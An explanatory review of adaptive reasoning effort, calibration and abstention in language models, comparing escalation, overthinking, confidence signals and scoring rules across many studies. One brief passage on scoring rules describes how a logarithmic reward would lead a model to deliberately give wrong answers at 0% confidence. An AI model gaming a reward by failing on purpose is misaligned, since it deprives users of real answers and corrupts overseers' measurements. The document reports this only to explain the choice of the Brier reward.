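*Ares* (2026) tested a trained router that selects low, medium or high effort before each step of an agent's task, based on the current web page and the agent's previous actions. The router cut reasoning tokens by up to 52.7% with little drop in task success. This is more encouraging for adaptive thinking than the self-routing result, although the router was separate from the model that did the work.

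### Trying again after a failure

In the version of escalation that Sun and colleagues tested, a model first attempts the task at its lowest reasoning setting, so nothing has to be predicted beforehand. If an outside check finds that the attempt failed, the model starts again at the highest setting, and the user pays for both attempts. The researchers calculated the results from runs they had already recorded.

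On every benchmark, escalation succeeded at least as often as always using the top setting, for every model. The median saving across models was 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, Sol's success rate rose from 83.0% to 88.6% while its cost fell by 17.4%. Kimi K3's success rate rose from 73.0% to 84.3% while its cost fell by 30.5%. Four of the eight models cost more with escalation on that benchmark because they failed the first attempt too often.

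Escalation's success rates could hardly have been lower than the fixed setting's, because escalation gets a second attempt after a failure and the fixed setting doesn't. Sun and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using the DeepSWE results to give every policy a second attempt. The table shows success rates and average cost per task.

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then top | Top, then top |
|---|---|---|---|
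| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |
| GLM-5.2 (high and max) | 52.7%, $4.78 | 57.5%, $5.50 | 61.5%, $6.14 |

Two attempts at the top setting succeeded most often for all five models. Escalation is cheaper, so the better policy depends on how much a failure costs. For Sol, starting at the top raises the success rate by 3.1 percentage points and costs $2.25 more per task. Ignoring waiting time, that is worthwhile if a failure costs more than about $73.

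Escalation also needs a reliable way to detect failure, which programmers often have and the tenant lacks. A model's confidence might work instead if it predicted its errors accurately enough.

The oracle allocation shows how much better a perfect choice of effort level could do. For each task, it takes the cheapest recorded run that succeeded, or the cheapest run overall if every setting failed. Sol's oracle score on Terminal-Bench must be at least the 88.6% that escalation achieved, because the oracle can choose from the same runs and several others. Sun and colleagues take the gap between the oracle and self-routing as evidence that choosing the right effort level remains unsolved.

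Part of that gap is luck. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task at each of five settings, at least one of the five runs will succeed 97% of the time. The oracle picks a successful run whenever there is one, so it would score 97% on such tasks even though all five settings are equally good. Separating good choices from luck would require repeated attempts at each setting, and the agent benchmarks had only one attempt per setting.

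### Adding the price of waiting

Sun and colleagues also estimated a total cost that includes the user's time:

total cost = API bill + hourly wage × tokens generated ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second)

They set the wage at $33.54, the average for all occupations in the United States. At that wage, a second of waiting costs 0.93 cents, close to the one cent assumed for the tenant. The careful answer about the lease takes about 62 seconds to generate, so the wait adds 58 cents to the bill of 19.5 cents.

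Waiting was the largest part of the total cost in most of their agent comparisons. For Terra on Terminal-Bench, it made up more than 80% of the cost at high and xhigh effort and with escalation. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Sol solved at every setting, a run at xhigh cost $1.24 in API charges and $4.62 in total.

Which policy is cheaper can depend on whether the cost includes time. The table compares the cost of escalation on Terminal-Bench with the cost of always using the highest setting tested.

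| Model | Change in API bill | Change in total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | −30.5% | −19.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −17.4% | −26.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −8.7% | −18.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | −4.8% | −19.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +8.2% | −5.1% |
| Inkling | +11.5% | +7.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | +38.8% | +20.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +88.3% | +54.2% |

The formula assumes that the user does nothing else during the wait, so somebody who starts an agent and goes to lunch loses much less than the calculated amount. It also leaves out time spent queuing, processing the prompt and running tools, so a user who is stuck waiting may lose more. A single wage can't represent both an idly curious tenant and one who has five minutes to post a notice. The formula also omits the harm from a wrong answer, so it can't be used to judge whether a slower but more accurate setting is worth choosing.

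### Two names for the same setting

According to its documentation, Claude Sonnet 5 uses high effort when a request doesn't mention effort, so stating "high" should make no difference. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) compared the two kinds of request by sending the model 30 AIME problems, five times each with "high" stated and five times each with the setting left out.

Stating the setting raised the average cost per call from 7.0 to 8.0 cents (95% confidence interval for the difference: 0.2 to 2.0 cents). Accuracy was 92.7% with the setting stated and 91.3% without it. The interval for that difference ran from a loss of 2.7 percentage points to a gain of 4.7, so the experiment can't show whether stating the setting improved accuracy. The average cost per correct answer was 8.7 cents with the setting stated and 7.7 cents without it.

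Moon always sent the request with the stated setting first and ran all the tests in one session, so the order or a temporary change in the service could explain the extra cost. Whatever the reason, a 15% difference between two supposedly identical settings suggests that small savings measured in single runs, such as the 4.8% for Terra, are unreliable.

One problem shows what can go wrong when a model decides for itself whether to think. When the effort setting was left out, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same wrong answer all five times, at $0.00065 per call, which is too little to pay for substantial reasoning. When the setting was explicitly "high", it again gave cheap wrong answers, but one call cost $0.39 and was right. The model could sometimes solve the problem by thinking at length, but it usually didn't do so. Moon chose this example after seeing the results, so it isn't evidence of how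 common such mistakes are.

### Higher effort in other tests

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared lower and higher reasoning settings in 36 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark. More reasoning gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. The paper's abstract describes this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the 21 include ties. Even without ties, the count could be due to chance, since 36 coin tosses give 21 or more heads about one time in five.

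The result supports the claim that more reasoning often didn't help those agents, but it is only weak evidence that more reasoning harmed them. It is also dated, because the four models came out in 2025 and the "high" setting gave the Claude models only 4,096 reasoning tokens. The same project found that agents that checked their work with tools were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Part of that correlation may exist because easier tasks leave more room for checking.

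Newer models gain more consistently from higher effort on some tasks. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on large company databases and workflows, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 33.3 at low effort to 45.1 at medium, 47.6 at high and 51.8 at xhigh. The GPT-6 and Claude models improved with each increase in effort. A few other models lost less than two points at some increases, which is within the margin of error.

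In other tests, the best effort level depends on the model and the task. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), agents train language models. GPT-5.1 Codex-Max did best at medium effort, possibly because longer reasoning filled its working memory and forced it to summarize its earlier work more often. Its successor, GPT-5.3 Codex, did better at high effort, though it used 2.8 times as many tokens. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, raising effort from low to high increased the accuracy of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%. Sol's accuracy also varied by topic, rising from 40% to 100% on driven pendulums and falling from 70% to 50% on stress in transparent materials, though each topic had only ten questions.

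Small samples make many such results hard to interpret. In *Reveree* (2026), which tests agents on reverse engineering, an Opus model scored 0.517 at low effort, 0.483 at high and 0.448 at xhigh. Those scores match 15, 14 and 13 successes out of 29, so each step down may represent a single challenge. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a particle physics analysis three times at each setting. No run at low effort exceeded 11% of the expert score. The average was 36% at medium, 49% at high and 38% at max, but the three medium runs ranged from 8% to 89%. Medium and max clearly differed only in price, which was $34 per run at medium and $69 at max.

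### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Anthropic tells users that, at too high an effort setting, Claude may reach a correct answer, keep checking and "talk itself out of it". Researchers call this overthinking, a term that also covers reasoning that is merely unnecessary. Anthropic suggests rerunning a familiar task one effort level lower and comparing the results. It is difficult to measure how often longer reasoning makes an answer worse.

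*When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested two older open models on 60 AIME problems, making them reason for set lengths. If a model began to finish early, software added "Wait" to make it continue. The accuracy of the better model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then slipped to 54.9% at 16,000, a drop of about half a problem out of 60.

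They also report that, after 12,000 tokens, 79 answers changed from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right. A net loss of 55 right answers on 60 problems would have cut accuracy by more than 90 points, so those counts don't fit the accuracy figures. They also checked responses that grew long without forcing and found that the longest were the least accurate. But harder problems produce longer reasoning, which could explain that pattern even if no answer got worse.

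Zhou, Rong and Lin separated these explanations in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026). Suppose four attempts are still running after 2,000 tokens and three of them have the right answer. If two of those three then finish, accuracy among the remaining attempts falls from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed. To measure changes within attempts, the researchers followed the same ones over time, using six models on mathematics problems. For a model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy among unfinished attempts fell by 4.4 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The attempts that kept going improved by 20.0 points, but losing the successful attempts that finished lowered the average by 24.4 points.

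They then measured the harm directly by letting a 1.5-billion-parameter model continue four times from each of 379 points where it already had the right answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.2 to 5.2. The model kept the right answer all four times at 348 of the points, and a small number of problems accounted for most of the losses.

This leaves little accuracy to gain by stopping early. Even a stopping rule with access to the correct answer, which ended each attempt at its best point, improved accuracy by only 1.8 points for the smaller model and 2.5 for the larger, though it used 39% fewer tokens. None of the 44 practical stopping rules tested on the smaller model improved accuracy while reducing token use. These are small models working on mathematics, so the figures may differ for a large assistant giving advice about a lease.

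Guan and colleagues report a much larger loss. In their six models, accuracy at the end of the reasoning was on average 9.03 points lower than at its peak, and 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after the peak. But picking the best of many noisy estimates, each based on 16 answers, exaggerates the peak. If the true accuracy were 50% at each of 30 points, the best estimate would still be around 75%. The loss was 1.83 points on a set of mathematics problems and 16.98 on GPQA.

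Stopping too soon does more damage. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) stopped seven models' reasoning on multiple-choice questions after a fixed number of tokens and made them answer. A limit of 1,500 tokens reduced the cost to 38% of a full run but lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 71.7%. A limit of 8,000 tokens reduced the cost to 74% and lowered accuracy to 76.2%.

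Longer reasoning clearly reduces accuracy in some cases, mostly on tasks that researchers designed to produce that effect. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told models that they had, for example, an apple and an orange, added irrelevant mathematics or computer code, and asked how many fruits there were. On the version with mathematics, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning budget grew. When the question contained five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest responses to 30% in its longest. The models kept returning to the irrelevant details, sometimes after considering the simple answer. On standard arithmetic tests, models stayed accurate when they reasoned for longer. A six-page lease has many clauses that don't affect the moving date, so it may resemble the fruit question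 more than an arithmetic test.

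## How reliable and how confident fast answers are

To decide well when to think longer, an assistant has to recognize which of its fast answers are likely to be wrong. It can then think longer or at least warn the user. A tenant who reads "probably 1 March, but I haven't checked for a minimum term" has a reason to recheck the lease before giving notice. In most experiments, reasoning makes answers more accurate, but results are mixed on whether it makes a model's confidence more trustworthy.

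### Measuring confidence

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, write perfect calibration as:

P(the answer is right | stated confidence = p) = p, for every p

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far a model falls short of this. Researchers sort its answers into groups by stated confidence and find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

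ECE = Σ (answers in the group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose an overconfident model answers 100 questions about leases:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 25 points |
| 75% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 15 points |

Its expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.21. Its average stated confidence is 87%, and its accuracy is 66%.

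A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence is no higher on right answers than on wrong ones. If this model gave every answer a confidence of 66%, its ECE would be zero, but the figure wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Many researchers therefore also report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the model in the example scores 0.55 with its actual confidence figures. AUROC matters more than ECE for deciding when to think longer, because a developer can correct general overconfidence by lowering all the figures, but lowering them doesn't improve their order.

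### Three different failures

A fast answer can be wrong, and a wrong answer given with high confidence does more harm because the user has less reason to check it. A model can also misjudge how much effort a question needs, answering quickly when more thought would have helped. A wrong guess about tomorrow's share price is not this kind of mistake, because more thought would not have improved it. But a model that gets the lease date right by luck has still made the mistake, because it should have checked.

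*Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that help separate these failures. The researchers tested Qwen3 models of several sizes on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with thinking switched on and off. All figures in the table are percentages of the full question set.

| Model size | Right without thinking | Right with thinking | Wrong answers that thinking corrected | Right answers that thinking lost |
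|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 24.7% | 31.6% | 12.3% | 5.4% |
| 8 billion | 52.2% | 56.4% | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| 32 billion | 61.2% | 65.1% | 10.2% | 6.3% |

Thinking corrected only about a quarter of the 8-billion-parameter model's wrong fast answers. The rest stayed wrong, so skipping thinking on those questions did not lower accuracy. For those questions, the best available fast answer was one that expressed doubt.

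Some of the changes in both directions are probably due to chance, since a model can answer the same question differently on two runs. But when Wang and colleagues read the reasoning behind the lost answers, they often found phrases such as "Wait, no, maybe that's not right". They argue that a model can use reasoning to derive a mathematical result from the facts in the question, but not to produce a fact it doesn't remember. Going over a half-remembered fact can bring in false associations.

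### Invented facts

More reasoning can reduce the number of facts a model makes up. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the title, abstract and other details of 1,000 scientific papers and asked it for 20 relevant references for each, without access to search. They then looked for each reference in four bibliographic databases.

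The databases confirmed 78.3% of the references at low effort and 84.8% at high effort. The share with no acceptable match fell from 12.4% to 6.8%, or from about 2.5 to 1.4 references in a list of 20. Some of the unmatched references may exist, and a confirmed reference may still be irrelevant to the paper.

The summaries of the model's reasoning also expressed caution more often at high effort. Within each effort level, however, lists with more cautious summaries weren't consistently more reliable, so a reader couldn't have used a summary's tone to pick out the lists that needed checking.

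Earlier results were less favourable. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without outside sources and found that, for most of them, longer thinking didn't consistently improve accuracy or reduce made-up answers. GPT-5 mini made up more answers when it thought longer, largely because it attempted more of the questions.

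The effect can also depend on the kind of question. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests models on situations where the truth is known. With thinking on, Claude Opus 4.6's error rate fell from 3.7% to 1.7% on questions it could answer by reading the material carefully, but rose from 20.1% to 25.2% on questions about what would happen next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed in the same way. This is possibly because predicting events requires imagining several steps, and longer reasoning gives the model more chances to make one up. Finding the minimum term in a lease is a reading task, while predicting how the landlord will react to a late notice is closer to the questions about what would happen next.

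### Confidence with and without reasoning

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that fast answers are overconfident. It compares six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions, and reports that the reasoning model was better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. That count is not entirely reliable, because the tables give identical scores throughout for two different models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, probably because of a copying error.

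A second experiment avoids this problem by changing the reasoning of a single model, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. In one version, Yoon and colleagues ended the reasoning as soon as it began. In another, they removed the passages where the model considered alternatives or went back over its work, leaving a direct argument for its answer. The table shows the results on TriviaQA.

| Reasoning | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
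|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Alternatives and backtracking removed | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Without reasoning, the model lost only three points of accuracy, but its calibration error more than tripled. One-sided reasoning was as accurate as complete reasoning, but as badly calibrated as no reasoning. Considering other answers therefore seems to improve calibration even when it doesn't change the answer. Adding "Wait" to make the model continue did not reliably improve calibration further.

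Other experiments have found that more reasoning can make models' stated confidence less accurate. Mei and colleagues ran o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at three levels of effort. On graduate-level science questions, high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and reduced the calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, accuracy rose only a little and the calibration error rose much more. Some questions were answered wrongly at every level. Accuracy on those is zero, so the calibration error equals the average stated confidence, which rose from low to high effort by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude.

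Newer models can show the same problem. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after solving each question. The later figure was often better. On logic problems, however, working through the problem made Claude's confidence less accurate (ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472) and less useful for finding mistakes (AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695). In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), thinking helped Qwen3 models find more of the false statements in one set of texts, but they also answered "uncertain" less often.

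Moderate effort may bring most of the benefit. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored GPT-5 by the average squared gap between its stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so a lower score is better. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high.

Results on numerical estimates are also mixed. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), models gave ranges that should have contained the true value 95% of the time, but only 9% to 44% of them did. Higher effort made the ranges wider but didn't significantly improve how often they contained the true value. In *QuantSightBench* (2026), a test of forecasting, more effort generally improved calibration, though GPT-5.1 gained very little.

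Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, report that overconfidence grew steadily with the thinking budget. In their test, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to guess how confident climate scientists were in a statement, rather than state its own confidence. It chose the right one of four labels 45.0% of the time at its best thinking budget and 88.3% of the time with web search. The statements come from public reports that print the label after the sentence, so the search may have found the answer. Even so, the result fits the trivia experiment, where thinking couldn't replace a missing fact.

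These experiments suggest that reasoning improves confidence mainly when it solves the problem or brings up serious alternatives. When the model lacks the knowledge or skill, longer reasoning can produce a more convincing case for the same wrong answer.

### Signals that a question needs thought

Asking a model how confident it is takes only a few tokens, but these results show that the reply can be misleading. Researchers have tried several other signals.

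One is whether several quick attempts agree. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Seer Self-Consistency*, have a model answer a question several times in parallel without reasoning, then calculate the entropy of the answers, a measure of how much they differ:

entropy = −Σ w × log w

Here *w* is each distinct answer's share of the attempts, with more weight given to attempts whose words the model considered more probable. The entropy is zero if all the attempts agree and reaches its maximum if they all differ. If the entropy is below a tenth of the maximum, the model reasons through the question once. If it is between a tenth and a third, the model makes half the usual number of reasoned attempts, and if it is higher, the model makes the full number. The model then takes the most common answer. If six of eight equally weighted attempts at the lease question gave 1 March and two gave 1 June,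 the entropy would be 27% of the maximum, so the model would make half the usual number of reasoned attempts.

The quick answers took less than 1% of the total time on competition problems. On graduate-level science questions, the method reduced a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average time from 54.8 to 29.8 seconds and its token use by 47%, while accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.5%. On AIME 2024, where most problems are hard, it reduced token use by only 18%.

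Ji and colleagues show that disagreement helps predict when extra attempts are worthwhile. Their model always reasons at least once, so they don't show that disagreement predicts when a model can safely skip reasoning. Attempts can also agree on a wrong answer. If all eight quick attempts take the date from the notice clause and miss the minimum term, the entropy is zero but the answer is wrong.

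Finding the probability a model assigns to its own answer takes even less computation, almost none, because the model already calculates a probability for every token it writes. The company running the model can see these probabilities, but outside developers often can't. He and Feng tested two versions of this signal on their mathematics problems, always sending the same number of problems to the slow model. When they chose problems at random, the slow model turned a wrong answer into a right one in 13.4% of cases. Choosing the answers with the lowest average probability raised this to 21.2%. Choosing those with the smallest margin between the two likeliest tokens gave 11.5%, no better than random selection. On the harder half of the problems, even the better rule slightly reduced overall accuracy, from 35.6% to 35.4%.

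Developers can also read a model's internal activity. As a transformer processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers, called hidden states, that the next layer uses. In *Adaptive Thinking*, Li, Hou and colleagues trained a small add-on to read the last layer's hidden states while the model processes the question. The add-on predicts how much repeated attempts would agree, without running them, and sets the thinking budget accordingly. It adds less than 0.1% to the computation. On models with up to 235 billion parameters, this method cut thinking tokens by 20% to 60% at the same accuracy.

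Hidden states remain informative after the model starts to reason. In *DyCon*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear formula on 600 mathematics problems. The formula uses the hidden state at each step to estimate how much reasoning is left. When the estimate is low, software makes the model less likely to write words that begin another round of checking. On MATH-500, this reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's average output from 3,955 tokens to 3,216, with accuracy unchanged at 92.0%.

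None of these signals directly measures how much thinking would improve the answer. A model's quick predictions of a share price may disagree completely even if more thinking wouldn't improve them, and a model may reason for thousands more tokens and still get a problem wrong. A better predictor would be trained on cases where researchers have both the fast answer and the slow one.

### Deciding after a draft

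The controller that He and Feng built, which decides whether to replace a fast model's draft, learned in this way. They define the utility of an answer as:

U = α × correctness − λ × tokens − ρ × format errors

The constants α, λ and ρ set how much each part matters. By the time the controller decides, the draft has already used its tokens, so their cost is the same either way and cancels out. The benefit of replacing the draft is:

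U<sub>slow</sub> − U<sub>fast</sub> = α × (change in correctness) − ρ × (change in format errors) − λ × slow tokens

These quantities are unknown until the slow model has run, so the controller estimates the benefit from the draft's length, any repetition in it, and signs of uncertainty. It replaces the draft if the estimate reaches a threshold. He and Feng used 2,000 separate problems to choose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy within a limit on calls to the slow model.

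The controller chose better than the confidence rules, but it missed most of the errors that the slow model could have corrected. Judging from the random selection, there were roughly 670 such errors among the 5,000 test problems, or about 13%. The controller found about 111 of them, or one in six. A lower threshold would catch more but would also require more slow calls.

Those corrections also used many tokens. Each slow call used about 6,300, and after subtracting the right drafts that slow reasoning made wrong, each additional right answer took about 50,000. The published utilities imply that a right answer justified only about 33,000 tokens, so keeping every draft scored higher (0.4789) than using the controller (0.4731). At 50 tokens per second, 50,000 tokens take about 17 minutes. That much time per additional right answer could be worthwhile for the tenant with $3,000 at risk, but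 not for the one who was just curious.

A controller that sees a draft has at least as much information as one that sees only the question. *CALIBER* (2026) draws a similar distinction between a model's confidence before and after it reasons. Before reasoning, the model can estimate only how likely it is to solve such a question, so *CALIBER* trains that estimate on the share of right answers in a group of attempts. It trains the later estimate on the result of a single attempt, because the model can then judge the particular answer it has produced.

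It is still unclear how much the draft helps in practice. He and Feng compared their controller with random choice and confidence rules, but not with a controller trained in the same way on the question alone. In Sun and colleagues' tests, models that chose their own effort from a task description did no better than chance, yet Li and colleagues saved many tokens using only hidden states from the question. The question evidently contains useful information that may not show up in a model's own choice of effort.

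Drafting first also delays the answers to questions that need thought. For the lease, a 100-token draft would add two seconds to a minute of reasoning, which hardly matters. But a draft of a ten-page report could take longer than the reasoning. The assistant also has to hold the draft back until the controller decides, or the tenant may act on a date that the final answer will correct.

### Fabricated details in Claude Code

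In April 2026, Boris from Anthropic's Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, linked details invented by the coding agent to a lack of reasoning. He was replying to a user who had complained about the agent and supplied five transcripts. Every request in them had used high effort.

According to bcherny, Claude had produced no reasoning on the turns where it made up a version number for the payment service Stripe, part of an identifier for a code change, and a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. bcherny suggested that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning, and offered a setting to turn adaptive thinking off while the team investigated. The user tried the setting and reported similarly poor results.

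Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published later that month, traced the wider complaints to three other changes, including a lower default effort level and a bug that deleted earlier reasoning. It doesn't mention adaptive thinking allocating too little reasoning. The diagnosis from the transcripts therefore remains an early finding, based on a few sessions chosen because they went wrong. Those transcripts don't show how often Claude skipped reasoning and was right, which we would need to know to tell whether skipping made errors more likely.

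The explanation is still plausible. Anthropic tells developers that Claude may answer a simple factual question without thinking, and a request for a version number looks simple. Thinking might help mainly by leading the agent to look the number up, since reasoning alone can't recover a number the model doesn't remember.

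## Abstaining, asking or thinking longer

An assistant that is unsure of the tenant's date has other options besides answering at once or thinking longer. It can say that it doesn't know, ask the tenant a question, look something up, or pass the question to a person. Each of these takes time or leaves the tenant without an answer for now, so an assistant can compare them with thinking longer just as it compares thinking longer with answering at once.

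### When to answer at all

Engineers faced this choice long before language models existed, in programs that sort inputs into categories. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for when such a program should reject an input instead of classifying it. In Chow's cost model, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* summarizes, a mistake has one cost and a rejection has another, and the program rejects an input when the expected cost of classifying it is higher than the cost of rejecting it. For an assistant that is right with probability *p*, the rule is to answer if:

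(1 − p) × cost of an error < cost of abstaining

This is the same as answering only if *p* is above 1 − (cost of abstaining ÷ cost of an error). Suppose "I don't know" would send the tenant who is about to give notice to an adviser who charges $150. With $3,000 at risk, the assistant should answer only if it is more than 95% sure. The curious tenant would lose a dollar from a wrong date and perhaps 50 cents' worth of satisfaction from no date, so the assistant need only be more than 50% sure. A fast answer that is right 80% of the time is therefore good enough for the curious tenant but not for the one about to give notice.

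*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) turns the threshold into a scoring rule for tests. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold stated in the instructions. The expected score for answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only if *p*, the chance of being right, is greater than the threshold *t*. An error loses 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%. At a threshold of zero an error loses nothing, so a guess can gain points but never lose them. Most benchmarks score answers this way. Of ten popular ones the paper lists, nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

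### A worked case

With a threshold of 75%, an error loses 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) If the assistant is 60% sure of its fast answer, giving that answer scores 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60 on average, which is worse than the zero for abstaining. If thinking would raise its confidence to 85%, answering would then score 0.85 − 0.15 × 3 = 0.40 on average, before any deduction for the delay. Thinking is the best choice if that deduction is less than 0.40 points, and abstaining is best if it is more.

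One point is the value to the user of getting a right answer instead of no answer. If a point is worth $10 to the tenant, thinking is worth up to $4, which pays for 400 seconds at one cent per second.

Thinking longer is more valuable when the assistant can still abstain afterwards. The figure of 0.40 is for an assistant that answers however the thinking turns out. Suppose thinking leaves it 95% sure in four cases out of five and 45% sure in the fifth. The average is still 85%, but if the assistant abstains in the fifth case, its expected score rises to 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.64. Thinking then becomes worthwhile even if the delay takes half a point off the score.

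All of this depends on accurate confidence estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors. A model with 95% confidence but only 70% accuracy would answer at a threshold of 75% and lose 0.2 points per question on average.

Models also have their own thresholds. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B, when not told when to abstain, tended to do so only if its confidence was below about 39%. That threshold would be right if a wrong answer lost only 0.63 points, which is too lenient even for the curious tenant. The model abstained more when the instructions set a higher threshold.

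### Training models to abstain

A score that penalizes wrong guesses can also be used as a training reward. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and −1 for an error, so the model gains by answering when it is more than 50% confident. This builds the same trade-off into the model for every user, as does AdaptThink's single bonus for skipping thought.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a model to follow whatever threshold the prompt states. An earlier team had tried this with the t/(1 − t) penalty, but its model made about the same number of errors at every threshold. He, He and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's division of each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which also causes trouble in training models when to think. Suppose four of eight responses to a question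 are wrong and the other four abstain. After the division, each wrong answer has an advantage of −1 and each abstention +1, whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9. The size of the penalty affects the advantages only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

He and colleagues left out the division. The heavy penalties at high thresholds could then dominate training, so they multiplied all rewards at a given threshold by (1 − t)<sup>b</sup>. This shrinks the rewards at high thresholds without changing the confidence at which answering breaks even. They raised *b* steadily from 0 to 1, so that the model first learned to distinguish the thresholds and then trained more stably.

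They tested a version with 4 billion parameters on eight benchmarks. As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model abstained on rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. A user who asked for 90% accuracy therefore still got only 81%. The model missed its targets by the most on SimpleQA Verified, a test of obscure facts where it was right less than 5% of the time when it could not abstain.

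A model can also abandon a question partway through its reasoning. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that uses a model's hidden states to estimate, after each token, the chance that its final answer will be right. The model stops when this estimate falls below the value of abstaining. On olympiad problems, a Qwen model was right 43% of the time when it answered everything. When it abstained on 90% of the problems, it was right on 91% of those it answered, compared with 75% for the best alternative method. Deciding from the question alone whether to abstain saves more tokens, because the model writes nothing on the problems it declines. At a 10% abstention rate, stopping partway saved 63% to 86% as many tokens as deciding from the question alone.

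### Training models to state their confidence

Instead of deciding whether to answer, a model can give its answer with a confidence figure and let the user apply a threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train for this with the following reward, where *correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

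The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, meaning a model gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. A model that is right 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60% confidence, but only 0.20 if it states 100%. When the stated confidence equals the true chance p, the expected reward is p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

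The logarithmic rule is a proper scoring rule, but here it would teach a model to fail on purpose. Its penalty for a confident error has no limit. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0% confidence scores zero, while an honest attempt with a 60% chance of success averages −0.07. Damani and colleagues prove that the Brier version never creates this incentive.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the needed paragraphs so the evidence was often incomplete. The table compares their method with ordinary training, which rewards only right answers.

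| Model | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error, same kind | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
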